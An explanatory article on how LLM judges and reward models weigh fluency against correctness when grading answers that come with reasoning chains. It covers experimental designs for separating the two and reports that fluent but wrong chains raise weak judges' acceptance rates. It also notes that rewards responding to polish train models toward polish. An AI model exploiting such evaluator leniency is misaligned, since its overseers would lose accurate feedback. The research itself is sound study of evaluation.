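# How evaluators judge final answers from reasoning chains: the separate effects of fluency and correctness

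## What is an evaluator judging when it sees both the reasoning and the answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Researchers call these steps a reasoning chain, a trace or a chain of thought, and they call the conclusion the final answer. For example, a model asked for the number of hours in February 2024 may note that 2024 was a leap year, multiply 29 days by 24 hours and answer 696. An evaluator then has to decide whether 696 is right, and often sees the steps as well as the answer.

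The evaluator may be a person, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare other models' outputs), or a reward model, which developers train to turn an output into a numerical score. A process reward model scores each step separately. Any of these evaluators may be given a well-written or badly written chain with correct or incorrect reasoning, and the answer can be right or wrong in each case. When an evaluator accepts an answer, the acceptance alone does not show whether the argument, the stated conclusion or the prose caused it.

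### Where the verdicts count

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, differ in what they require evaluators to judge. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents two tests built from problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the first, which has 400 problems, an LLM judge extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, so the quality of the steps doesn't affect the mark. In the second, which has 60 problems, human experts mark solutions from 0 to 7 and give credit only for correct and relevant reasoning. The paper uses both tests because a flawed solution can still reach the right answer, and guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it.

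An evaluator's judgments matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely in future. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, from process rewards, which give feedback on the steps. An outcome reward gives the same score to every path to the right answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. If a process reward responds to polish, training will make the model's reasoning more polished.

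LLM judges also rank models and label training data. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setups, in which the judge either picks the better of two answers or grades one answer on a scale, with or without a reference solution. LLM judges are attractive because human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to scale.

People still read reasoning chains to find a bug, learn a method or check what a software agent has done. For these readers, judging only the final answer may not be enough. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single wrong intermediate step can spoil whatever someone builds on it, even if the final answer is correct.

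### Correctness, validity, factuality and fluency

Answer correctness is whether the final answer is true, which in practice means whether it matches the reference answer. Reasoning validity is whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. Factuality is whether the statements in the chain are true.

Validity and factuality are easy to confuse because one sentence can fail on both counts. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish two faults using the sentence "Albert Einstein died in 1955" with the year changed to 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the sentence contradicts the question. If the earlier steps establish that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the sentence is an invalid inference. It is also false regardless of what the question and earlier steps contain. Many scoring schemes do not separate these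 faults. The factuality rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) requires steps to be both factually correct and grounded in the problem, and it deducts points for unsupported assumptions and invented facts.

Psychologists use "fluency" to describe a reader's experience. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) defines processing fluency as the subjective experience of ease in processing a stimulus. Print contrast, repetition, rhyme and coherent text can all raise it. We can also use the term for how easily a reasoning chain reads, without assuming that a reward model has such an experience. Fluency in this sense covers at least the wording (grammar, sentence length, choice of words), the coherence (whether the steps fit together) and the tone (how confident or hesitant the chain sounds).

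Coherence is hard to classify because it is closely tied to the argument. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a chain that includes the step "Next, we add 42 to 16" without having explained where 42 came from. The step may be valid, since a reader could derive the 42, but the chain is not coherent. Evaluators can reasonably disagree about such a gap. The grading prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tells the judge to disregard writing style but lists skipped steps as reasoning flaws, alongside arithmetic errors. Under Lee and Hockenmaier's definitions, a skipped step makes a chain less coherent but can leave it valid.

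### One problem, four combinations

The February problem is small enough to show how steps and answers come apart. The correct answer is 696.

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid steps** | 2024 was a leap year, so February had 29 days. 29 × 24 = 696. Answer: 696. | February 2024 had 28 days. 28 × 24 = 672. Answer: 672. |
| **Invalid steps** | February had 29 days. 29 × 20 = 560 and 29 × 4 = 136. 560 + 136 = 696. Answer: 696. | February had 29 days. 29 × 20 = 580 and 29 × 4 = 126. 580 + 126 = 706. Answer: 706. |

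The chain that ends in 672 contains no bad inference. It correctly converts 28 days to 672 hours, but the figure of 28 days comes from a false statement about the calendar. If every statement in a chain is true and every step follows, the conclusion must also be true, so valid steps can accompany a wrong answer only if the chain contains a false premise or the last line miscopies the result. An experiment that pairs valid steps with a wrong answer therefore also changes factuality or breaks the link between argument and conclusion. A grader who counts every false statement as an invalid step would find almost no chains with valid steps and a wrong answer.

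The invalid chain that ends in 696 gets there because 560 is 20 too low and 136 is 20 too high, so the errors cancel. Mang and colleagues catalogue other ways that invalid reasoning can lead to a correct answer. A solver cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is correct. Another finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. In what they call a miracle step, the right expression appears without any derivation after confused or disconnected working. Lee and Hockenmaier note that chains with invalid steps and correct answers are easy to find on hard problems.

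None of this has touched the prose. Here is the chain that ends in 706, written fluently:

> Because 2024 was a leap year, February had 29 days. To convert days to hours, split 24 into 20 and 4. Twenty times 29 is 580, and four times 29 is 126. Adding the two parts gives 706 hours.

And here it is again, clumsily:

> 126, that is the 4 times with 29. Leap year so 29 the days are. Hours is 24, it splits 20 and 4, I think. Then 580 from the 20 one. Both of them added is 706 hours maybe.

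The two versions share their error (four times 29 is 116) and their answer, so an evaluator whose verdict depends on the mathematics should treat them alike. But the second version is worse in three ways: its grammar is broken, the 4 appears before its explanation, and the wording is hedged. If an evaluator accepted the first and rejected the second, nobody could tell from that pair which of the three differences had mattered, which is why it matters so much how experimenters edit chains.

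### Should the chain count at all?

When an evaluator is asked only whether the final answer is correct, there is a case for ignoring the reasoning chain. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) uses *q* for the question, *r* for the reasoning chain, *a* for the final answer and *a\** for the true answer. The answer is correct when *a* = *a\**, a condition that does not include *r*. A judge can be given the question and the answer, *J*(*q*, *a*), or the chain as well, *J*(*q*, *a*, *r*). On this view, a judge that strictly follows the instruction to assess the answer gives the same verdict either way, and one whose verdict on the same answer changes with *r* has been influenced by something outside the definition of a correct answer.

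The view has some support in logic, because inferring that a conclusion is false from a bad argument for it is a fallacy, called the argument from fallacy. An evaluator commits it by rejecting the correct answer, 696, because the chain contains the error "29 × 20 = 560". Tu and colleagues regard the flawed chain with a correct answer as the most critical case for this reason. They add that such mismatches are to be expected, since developers typically train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, without supervising the quality of the steps.

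The chain can carry information about the answer, as Tu and colleagues also argue. The definition of correctness determines what the evaluator is judging, but it doesn't limit the evidence the evaluator may use. An evaluator with a reference answer of 696 can reject 672 whatever the chain contains. Without a reference answer, a person who sees only "672" has to solve the problem from scratch. If the chain is visible, the same person can see the claim that February 2024 had 28 days, look at a calendar and reject the answer within seconds.

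Tu and colleagues doubt how much this helps an evaluator that could not have judged the answer unaided. Checking a chain means verifying several steps, catching subtle errors and keeping track of the facts, and they think this usually takes more ability than judging the answer. That seems right for a long proof or an obscure subject, but too pessimistic for problems like the February one, where checking each step is easier than solving the whole problem. So the value of the chain depends on the evaluator and the problem, and the argument for ignoring it is strongest when the evaluator has a reference answer or can reliably work out the answer itself.

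### When a chain is evidence

The reply still needs a condition, since not everything in a chain bears on the answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, supplies one. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after seeing a feature = odds before × P(feature | right answer) / P(feature | wrong answer)

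The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the probability of finding the feature when the answer is right, and its denominator is the probability of finding it when the answer is wrong. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the answer is right, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Under the weak likelihood principle, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), something is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. So even a feature that is very common in chains with right answers helps an evaluator recognise them only if it is less common in chains with wrong answers.

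Some invented numbers show what follows. Imagine 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong, so that the odds start at 1.5.

| Feature of the chain (all figures invented) | Right answers with it, of 60 | Wrong answers with it, of 40 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an answer with it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step passes a check | 54 | 4 | 9 | 93% |
| Fluent, from a model whose wrong chains often read badly | 48 | 16 | 2 | 75% |
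| Fluent, from a model whose chains all read equally well | 54 | 36 | 1 | 60% |
| Fluent, from a model whose wrong chains read better | 42 | 36 | 0.78 | 54% |

With the first of the three models, fluency raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 75%, so an evaluator with no better evidence should consider it. With the second model, wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, so the chance stays at 60% after the evaluator reads the chain. With the third, fluency slightly lowers the chance that the answer is right.

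If an evaluator learns on the first model to accept every fluent answer and then applies the same rule to the second, its pass rate (the share of all answers it accepts) rises from 64% to 90%, and its false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) rises from 40% to 90%. The same rule gives different results because the second model produces a different population of chains, and the likelihood ratio depends on that population.

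The row about checked steps also partly supports each side of the dispute. Of the 42 chains that fail the check, 36 end in a wrong answer and 6 in a right one, so a failed check lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 14%. A flaw in the reasoning is strong evidence that the answer is wrong, but not proof, and an evaluator that rejects all 42 chains also rejects six correct answers.

Reber and Unkelbach use the same rule to defend fluency as a cue to truth, but only for statements that a person has met before. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The likelihood ratio is then 1, as it is for the model whose chains all read equally well, so the probability that a fluent statement is true depends only on the base rate, which is the share of true statements among those the person has met. If most of those were true, a person who believes the fluent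 ones will be right more than half the time. A footnote in their paper gives the opposite case, from a reviewer who counted every possible statement and not only those a person has met. If one statement in 1,000 is true, and a third of the true statements but only one in 1,000 of the false ones are fluent, the likelihood ratio is above 300. Fluency is then strong evidence of truth, but a fluent statement still has only about a one in four chance of being true.

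Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect true statements to be more fluent. First, there is one true figure for the height of the Cheops pyramid and any number of false ones, so people should encounter the true one more often. Second, true statements are consistent with one another, while a set that contains falsehoods may contradict itself. The second reason applies only partly to reasoning chains, because an early error need not lead to a contradiction. The chain that puts 28 days in February 2024 is orderly despite its error. So is an example from Tu and colleagues, a chain about the Green Day song "21 Guns" that places the song on the wrong album and then, consistently and plausibly, names the wrong woman as the girl in its video.

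An evaluator that has already checked the steps should give credit for fluency only if, among the chains that passed the check, the fluent ones are more often right than the clumsy ones. If the check was thorough, fluency can add almost nothing, and an evaluator that still gives credit for it is counting the same evidence twice or counting something that is not evidence. An evaluator that cannot check the steps has more reason to rely on fluency, but it cannot tell whether fluency suggests a right or a wrong answer unless it also knows how the generating model writes when it is wrong.

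## How can fluency and correctness be varied independently?

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. People's judgments of an argument often seem to be influenced by whether they believe its conclusion. Everyday arguments can't confirm this, because good arguments tend to have believable conclusions. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard separated validity from believability using syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They used valid and invalid syllogisms, and gave each kind both believable and unbelievable conclusions. This is called a factorial design, which tests combinations of two or more properties.

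One pair of premises shows how it works. Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which everyone believes. Participants had to take the premises as true and say whether the conclusion followed, so their opinions about cigarettes should have made no difference. Over the paper's three experiments, they accepted conclusions at these rates:

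| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% | 72.5% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% | 40.5% |
| **Average** | 80% | 33% | |

The main effect of a property is the average difference it makes across the levels of the other property. For validity it is 72.5 − 40.5 = 32 percentage points, and for believability it is 80 − 33 = 47 percentage points. So people responded to the logic, but more to whether the conclusion was believable.

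An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one property depends on the other. Believability raised acceptance by 33 points when the argument was valid (89 − 56) and by 61 points when it was invalid (71 − 10). The interaction is the difference between those effects, 28 points. Validity raised acceptance by 46 points when the conclusion was unbelievable and by 18 points when it was believable, which gives the same difference.

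An experimenter who tested only the top-left and bottom-right cells would find a gap of 79 points, the sum of the two main effects, 32 and 47. The experimenter could not separate the two effects using those cells alone, and might attribute the whole gap to logic. Collections of natural reasoning chains have the same weakness if sound reasoning mostly leads to right answers.

Percentages can also create or hide an interaction, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. Odds have no upper limit, and believability multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 6 for valid arguments and about 22 for invalid ones, so in this case the interaction appears in odds as well.

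### From syllogisms to reasoning chains

An experiment on reasoning chains has to cross fluency, reasoning validity and answer correctness, which makes eight cells with two levels of each. The evaluator's task also differs from the one Evans and colleagues set. They asked about the argument, so any effect of believability was a mistake. An evaluator judging the final answer may reasonably treat an invalid step as evidence against it, so an effect of validity isn't a mistake in itself.

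If an experimenter presents every right and every wrong answer in both a fluent and a clumsy version, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 1 by design and is no evidence of whether an answer is right. The evaluator doesn't know this. If fluency still affects its judgments, the experiment shows that the evaluator relies on fluency, but not whether that would be sensible with the chains it usually sees.

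Varying more properties also requires more data. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people to check a model's reasoning about moral scenarios, each consisting of a picture and a short text. They crossed four versions of the reasoning (clean, or with an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail) with two verdicts and three tones. Each person saw one item, so an even split would put about 33 people in each of the 24 combinations. A rate near 50% in a group that size has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. An interaction calculated from four such groups has a margin of about 34 points, wider than the 28 points in the syllogism data. Main effects are easier to detect because they average over the other properties.

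### Editing one chain in seven ways

To fill the cells, experimenters usually take one chain and edit it. Here is a sound solution to the problem of the hours in February 2024:

> 2024 was a leap year, so February had 29 days. 29 × 20 = 580 and 29 × 4 = 116. 580 + 116 = 696. Answer: 696.

| Edit | The chain afterwards | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant sentence | The Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. 2024 was a leap year, so February had 29 days. 29 × 20 = 580 and 29 × 4 = 116. 580 + 116 = 696. Answer: 696. | All the original steps and the answer |
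| Insert an error | 2024 was a leap year, so February had 29 days. 29 × 20 = 580 and 29 × 4 = 117. 580 + 116 = 696. Answer: 696. | Length, wording and answer |
| Remove a step | 2024 was a leap year, so February had 29 days. 580 + 116 = 696. Answer: 696. | The other steps and the answer |
| Shuffle the steps | 580 + 116 = 696. 29 × 20 = 580 and 29 × 4 = 116. 2024 was a leap year, so February had 29 days. Answer: 696. | Every word, the length and the answer |
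| Substitute markers of certainty | 2024 was definitely a leap year, so February clearly had 29 days. 29 × 20 = 580 and 29 × 4 = 116. 580 + 116 = 696. Answer: 696. | The calculations, the answer and most of the length |
| Rewrite the style | Because 2024 was a leap year, February had 29 days. Twenty times 29 is 580, four times 29 is 116, and together they make 696. Answer: 696. | The calculations and the answer, if the rewriter is careful |
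| Replace the final answer | 2024 was a leap year, so February had 29 days. 29 × 20 = 580 and 29 × 4 = 116. 580 + 116 = 696. Answer: 697. | Every step |

Tu and colleagues insert four irrelevant general-knowledge statements, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start or end of a chain. They describe this as disrupting fluency, but each statement is grammatical and true, so the edit damages the chain's coherence rather than the quality of its wording. It also makes the chain longer and adds text that a solver would not normally write, and a judge might object to either. Their next edit isolates correctness better, because changing "365 days" to "100 days" makes the statement false while keeping its length and irrelevance constant. However, the answer does not depend on this statement, and a judge might react differently to a false premise that the answer does depend on.

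Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studies models that read a finished chain and then give their own answer. Although these models don't grade the chain, a grading experiment can use the same edits to introduce errors. A program swaps plus for minus or multiplication for division, or adds one to a number, so a corrupted step keeps its length and structure but no longer agrees with the rest of the chain. In the table, 29 × 4 becomes 117, but the next step still adds 116, so the chain contains a contradiction as well as a miscalculation. Carrying the 117 forward would remove the contradiction but change the answer to 697. To keep both consistency and the right answer, the experimenter has to add another error that cancels the first.

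**Removed and shuffled steps.** In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 mathematics solutions with flawed reasoning and correct answers. They deleted an essential step from some and shuffled the steps in others. Deletion shortens the chain, while shuffling keeps every word but can separate a "so" or "then" from the step it refers to. By Lee and Hockenmaier's definitions, many of these chains are incoherent rather than invalid. Sun and colleagues count them all as invalid, and their grading instructions include a shuffled solution that earns 1 out of 3. A judge that gives a shuffled chain full marks has not followed those instructions, but it has not necessarily accepted a bad inference.

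Their other two edits show how much can vary under the same label. For "missing premises" they deleted information from the question and left the solution unchanged. If the February question no longer mentioned the year, the chain's claim about 2024 would become an unsupported assumption. For "circular reasoning" they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write a new solution that merely asserts the answer. One solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that a collection contains 20 toy trucks. They prompted the model for an academic style and an extremely confident, verbose tone, so validity, tone, wording and length all changed at once. As a result, we cannot tell from a judge's verdict on these solutions which change the judge responded to.

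Park and colleagues make reasoning chains sound hedged with words such as "might", "possibly" and "seems", and confident with words such as "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt". These edits can change the argument as well as its style. For example, if February only *may* have had 29 days, it doesn't follow that it had 696 hours. The paper describes neutral chains in one place as containing moderate markers such as "likely", and in another as having their original wording before any tone edit. If the second description is right, comparing neutral with confident chains also compares unedited with edited text. Comparing hedged with confident chains avoids this problem because both are edited.

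Rewriting the whole chain in a different style is the broadest edit and comes closest to what people mean by a chain that reads well or badly. It can change sentence length, vocabulary, layout, tone and the order of the steps together, so the experimenter cannot tell which change caused an effect. The rewriter may also correct a mistake that the experimenter wanted to keep.

Changing only the final answer keeps the reasoning constant more exactly than any other edit. For one of their tests, Sun and colleagues take flawed chains that a model had accepted and change each whole-number answer from *N* to *N* + 1. Garcia replaces the last line of a correct solution with a plausible wrong number. However, the new answer contradicts the step just above it. If that step gives 696 and the answer is changed to 697, an evaluator could reject 697 because it is false or only because it doesn't match 696.

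### Length and visible edits

Judges and reward models may prefer long or short answers, so any edit that adds or removes text needs a control for length. The simplest control is to replace words instead of adding them, as with the change from 365 to 100 days. If an experiment has to add sentences, a comparison version of the chain can receive the same amount of relevant text, such as a restatement of the question. If an experiment deletes text, the comparison version needs a matching deletion of something redundant. Park and colleagues checked their tone edits by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The versions differed by 1.5 tokens on average, too little to explain much.

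It is harder to prevent evaluators from noticing the edit itself. Four facts about astronomy at the start of an answer about a pop song look as if they were pasted in by mistake, and an evaluator might distrust the answer for that reason alone. When Park and colleagues remove a sentence, they adjust the transitions around it so that no leftover connective reveals the gap. This keeps the chain natural but also makes the omission harder to find, so a low detection rate partly reflects how well the experimenters smoothed the transitions.

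Sun and colleagues worried that wrong solutions written by Gemini 3 Flash might have a recognisable style. They had it write 240 more that imitated the tone, sentence structure and notation of the original correct solutions. In one original, a customer who owes 18,000 pounds pays 3,000, and the solution divides the remaining 15,000 into six instalments of 2,500. The imitation uses the same sentences but puts the remainder at 12,000 and the instalments at 2,000. Five models still marked down 89% to 99.6% of these solutions, so a recognisable style does not explain their success at detecting wrong answers. The test doesn't cover the circular solutions, whose style differed by design.

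A more general control is a harmless edit, which changes the text but leaves the reasoning correct. In the February chain, an experimenter could put 29 × 4 before 29 × 20. If evaluators reject harmlessly edited chains more often than unedited ones, they are reacting partly to the editing. The fair comparison is then between chains with harmless edits and chains with edits that introduce an error.

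### Evaluators who can answer without the chain

An evaluator that already knows the answer may ignore the chain, making edits to it seem to have no effect. Garcia controls for this with a question-only condition, in which the model receives no chain. Results about the chain count as interpretable only if accuracy is higher with the chain than without it by a statistically significant margin.

On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the small model Qwen 2.5-3B met this requirement, with 97% accuracy when given the chain and 6% when given only the question. On a harder set of 60 synthetic problems, it scored 18.3% with the chain and 8.3% without. That gap could easily be due to chance in so small a sample (p = 0.18), and Garcia treats the model's results on this set only as descriptive. Phi-3-mini met the requirement on the same problems, scoring 80% with the chain and 23.3%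 without. Whether a problem set is suitable therefore depends on the model.

For a judge, the equivalent is Tu and colleagues' condition without the chain. A low score in a question-only condition also rules out less if the evaluator can write out its own working before giving a verdict, because it may then solve problems it could not answer at once.

The models that Sun and colleagues tested could solve at least 94.7% of the problems by themselves, so a question-only test could not have ruled out that they ignored the chain. Sun and colleagues instead used sound and flawed solutions that both reach the correct answer, so a judge that only compares the answer with its own result will give both the same mark. They drew each human participant's 12 items from different original problems, so nobody graded a solution to a problem they had already solved.

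### Answer text left in the chain

When the answer appears in several places in a chain, it is difficult to test whether an evaluator uses the steps or just looks for a stated answer. In the February chain, 696 appears in the last calculation and again in the answer line. Replacing only the answer line leaves the right number in the calculation, and corrupting the last part of the chain may change the answer line as well as the reasoning.

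Garcia argues that many earlier studies made the second mistake. They corrupted the beginning, middle or end of a chain and inferred that the important reasoning took place wherever corruption reduced accuracy most. But if the chain ends with "The answer is 24", corrupting the end also corrupts the stated answer. The control is to delete that line, keep the reasoning and repeat the corruption. If the end of the chain mattered because of its reasoning, corrupting it should still reduce accuracy as much as before.

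Garcia replaced the deleted answer line with a placeholder, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With this text in an otherwise uncorrupted chain, Phi-3-mini gave its answer with the sign reversed in 58 of 100 cases, and the larger Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 94 of 100. A blander placeholder, "The calculation above gives the result.", raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy on uncorrupted chains from 41% to 90%. Qwen 2.5-7B recovered only to 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was present. A control edit therefore needs its own baseline, because filler that seems neutral to the experimenter may still change the model's answers.

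### Valid steps with a wrong answer

A complete design needs all four combinations of reasoning and answer, including valid steps with a wrong answer, as in the 672 example. Sun and colleagues leave that combination out and use only sound solutions with right answers, flawed solutions with right answers, and flawed solutions with wrong answers. These three are enough to measure the effect of the reasoning when the answer is right and the effect of the answer when the reasoning is flawed, but not the interaction between the two. In the syllogism table, for example, we couldn't tell without the 56% that believability mattered less for valid arguments.

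Garcia fills the cell by changing the answer line, with 300 GSM8K problems in each condition for the smaller of two models:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | A | B |
| **Corrupted reasoning** | C | D |

The model's accuracy in each cell then shows whether it follows the reasoning or the answer line. Accuracy should be high in A and B and low in C and D if the model follows the reasoning, but high in A and C and low in B and D if it follows the answer line. Comparing B with C is especially informative because their predicted order reverses between the two cases. One limitation of this design is that B contains a contradiction and A does not, so moving from A to B changes both whether the answer is true and whether it agrees with the steps.

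A false premise, as in the chain that ends in 672, avoids a contradiction between the steps and the answer but introduces a factual error. An experimenter could use both this chain and the one whose answer line contradicts its steps. If an evaluator rejects both, neither the contradiction nor the factual error can explain both rejections on its own.

Evans and colleagues could pair coherent reasoning with a wrong answer because they told people to assume that the premises were true. Park and colleagues do it by using moral questions, on which a coherent argument can support either verdict. They pair each of 400 scenarios with one verdict that matches the label in an existing benchmark and one that doesn't. A "wrong" verdict in their study is therefore one that the benchmark's annotators disagreed with, which is a weaker standard of error than a mistake in arithmetic.

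### Checking the edited chains

Because edits have side effects, someone needs to read the results. Park and colleagues used a language model to screen the clean chains for errors, and two co-authors then checked every chain. They agreed in 96.6% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1) of 0.87. The two worked separately and did not know which condition a chain would enter, but as co-authors they were not independent of the study.

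Two annotators examined a sample of 120 edited chains, 40 for each type of error. The intended error was present in 95.8% of them and an unintended one in 3.3%, and 97.5% remained coherent. Most of the unintended errors were borderline omissions that resulted from adding a contradiction. Scores from an automatic tool for evaluating reasoning chains showed the same overlap. Contradiction edits worsened the self-consistency score by 1.04 standard deviations, as intended, but they also worsened the missing-step score by 1.24. Park and colleagues regard this as an expected result of negating an important step, but people who notice a contradiction may still be responding partly to a gap in the argument.

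A model can't replace the human check entirely, because it may report no accidental omissions when some are present. Park and colleagues tested a model checker on chains whose errors people had confirmed. The checker found 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given definitions of each error type. It wrongly flagged 20% of the clean chains in both cases. When told to look for missing premises, it found 90% of the omissions but wrongly flagged half of the clean chains.

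### Correcting for automatic rewrites

Human editors are slow, so experimenters increasingly ask a language model to change one property of a text and nothing else. But models don't reliably leave the rest alone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrects spelling almost regardless of which property it is asked to change. When asked to rewrite a film review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" so that it did not start with a vowel, GPT-4o returned "Great to see some of my favorite stars", which also corrected the typos.

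A reward model gave the original −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, so a direct comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues solve this by having the language model rewrite the rewrite, restoring the initial vowel. The result, "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", also scored −5.6. The two rewrites' scores differ by 0 because both are free of typing errors.

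In their notation, *R*(*y*) is the reward for a text *y* (leaving out the prompt), and Re(*y*, 1) and Re(*y*, 0) are rewrites of it with and without the property of interest. The estimate for one text depends on where it started:

- if the original has the property, *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0));
- if the original lacks it, *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

Averaging over all texts gives the overall effect. Averaging each of the two groups separately is also useful, because making a clumsy chain fluent may not change its score by the same amount as making a fluent chain clumsy.

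The correction depends on two assumptions. One is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that the model is as likely to fix spelling when it adds the property as when it removes it. The other is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the target property together with everything that rewriting leaves alone, and one for the accidental changes. With a single rewrite, the measured difference is then

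true effect + (reward for the original's incidental features − reward for the rewriter's incidental features).

For the film review, the true effect is about 0 and the bracketed expression equals −2. With two rewrites, both terms in the brackets come from the rewriter, and they cancel on average.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a property that they assumed should not affect a reward model's score, namely whether a review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did, and increased the share of misspelled words step by step. Comparing the two groups' average scores produced a growing estimated penalty for vowels, and so did the single rewrite. The double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero throughout. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

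The assumptions are less likely to hold for reasoning chains. A model asked to make the clumsy chain ending in 706 more fluent might well also correct the error 4 × 29 = 126, while a model asked to make a fluent chain clumsy has no reason to correct the arithmetic and could add a mistake. The accidental changes would then depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the double rewrite would attribute the effect of a corrected step to fluency.

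Such repairs would also undermine any measurement of whether the effect of fluency depends on the validity of the steps. The method can estimate that effect separately for valid and invalid chains as long as rewriting never changes validity. If rewriting sometimes repairs invalid steps, validity becomes one of the accidental changes, and the method works only if fluency has the same effect on valid and invalid chains. An experimenter who wants to compare the two effects therefore has to confirm, after each rewrite, that the chain still contains the same errors and the same answer.

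## Does seeing the reasoning make an LLM judge more accurate, or only more lenient or strict?

Tu and colleagues gave questions to a generator model, then showed a judge either the model's final answer alone or the answer with its unedited reasoning chain.

Tu and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as their main generator, along with two larger Qwen3 models and the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. They tested ten models as judges. They class GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong because of their size and their accuracy on factual questions, and the other seven, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GLM-4 families, as weak. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (facts that must be combined), GSM8K (the grade-school word problems that Garcia also used) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

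Tu and colleagues instructed the judge to reply with only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. The judge therefore couldn't write out any reasoning before its verdict, a restriction they attribute to computing costs. Judges that reason first may behave differently. The wording also sets a high standard of proof, because a judge that thinks an answer is probably right but isn't sure should say "uncertain", which the experiment counts as a rejection.

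### Opposite reactions to the same chains

Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of the Natural Questions items correctly. All seven weak judges accepted more of its answers when they saw the reasoning chains. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the pass rate rose from 57.8% to 88.0%. The strong judges accepted fewer answers when they saw the chains. Claude's pass rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 55.8% to 35.4%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 44.0% to 41.2%.

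Agreement with the truth fell from 58.2% to 33.2% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude. Tu and colleagues conclude that fluent chains mislead weak judges, while strong judges can partly use the chains as evidence. One of their examples shows how a chain could help. Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but the reference answer is 1957. Its chain mentions that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, which gives a judge with partial knowledge of the date a specific alternative to consider.

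But the same chain also contains "Hmm" and "I need to make sure", and a judge might output "uncertain" just because the chain sounds uncertain. Agreement with the truth can't show which explanation is right, because most answers in this set are wrong and almost anything that makes a judge stricter will raise its agreement. A judge that rejected every answer would agree with the truth 76.8% of the time, better than Claude did without the chain.

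### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* sets out its assumptions. Each item gives the evaluator some amount of evidence. When the items are answers, right ones give more evidence on average than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap. The evaluator accepts an answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the two distributions are. An evaluator can move its criterion without changing its sensitivity, in which case it accepts more right and wrong answers, or fewer of both.

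If both distributions are normal and have the same variance, two acceptance rates are enough to calculate both quantities. Let *H* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is the false acceptance rate. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

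- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A *d′* of 0 means the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. A negative *c* means the judge is lenient, and a positive *c* means it is strict.

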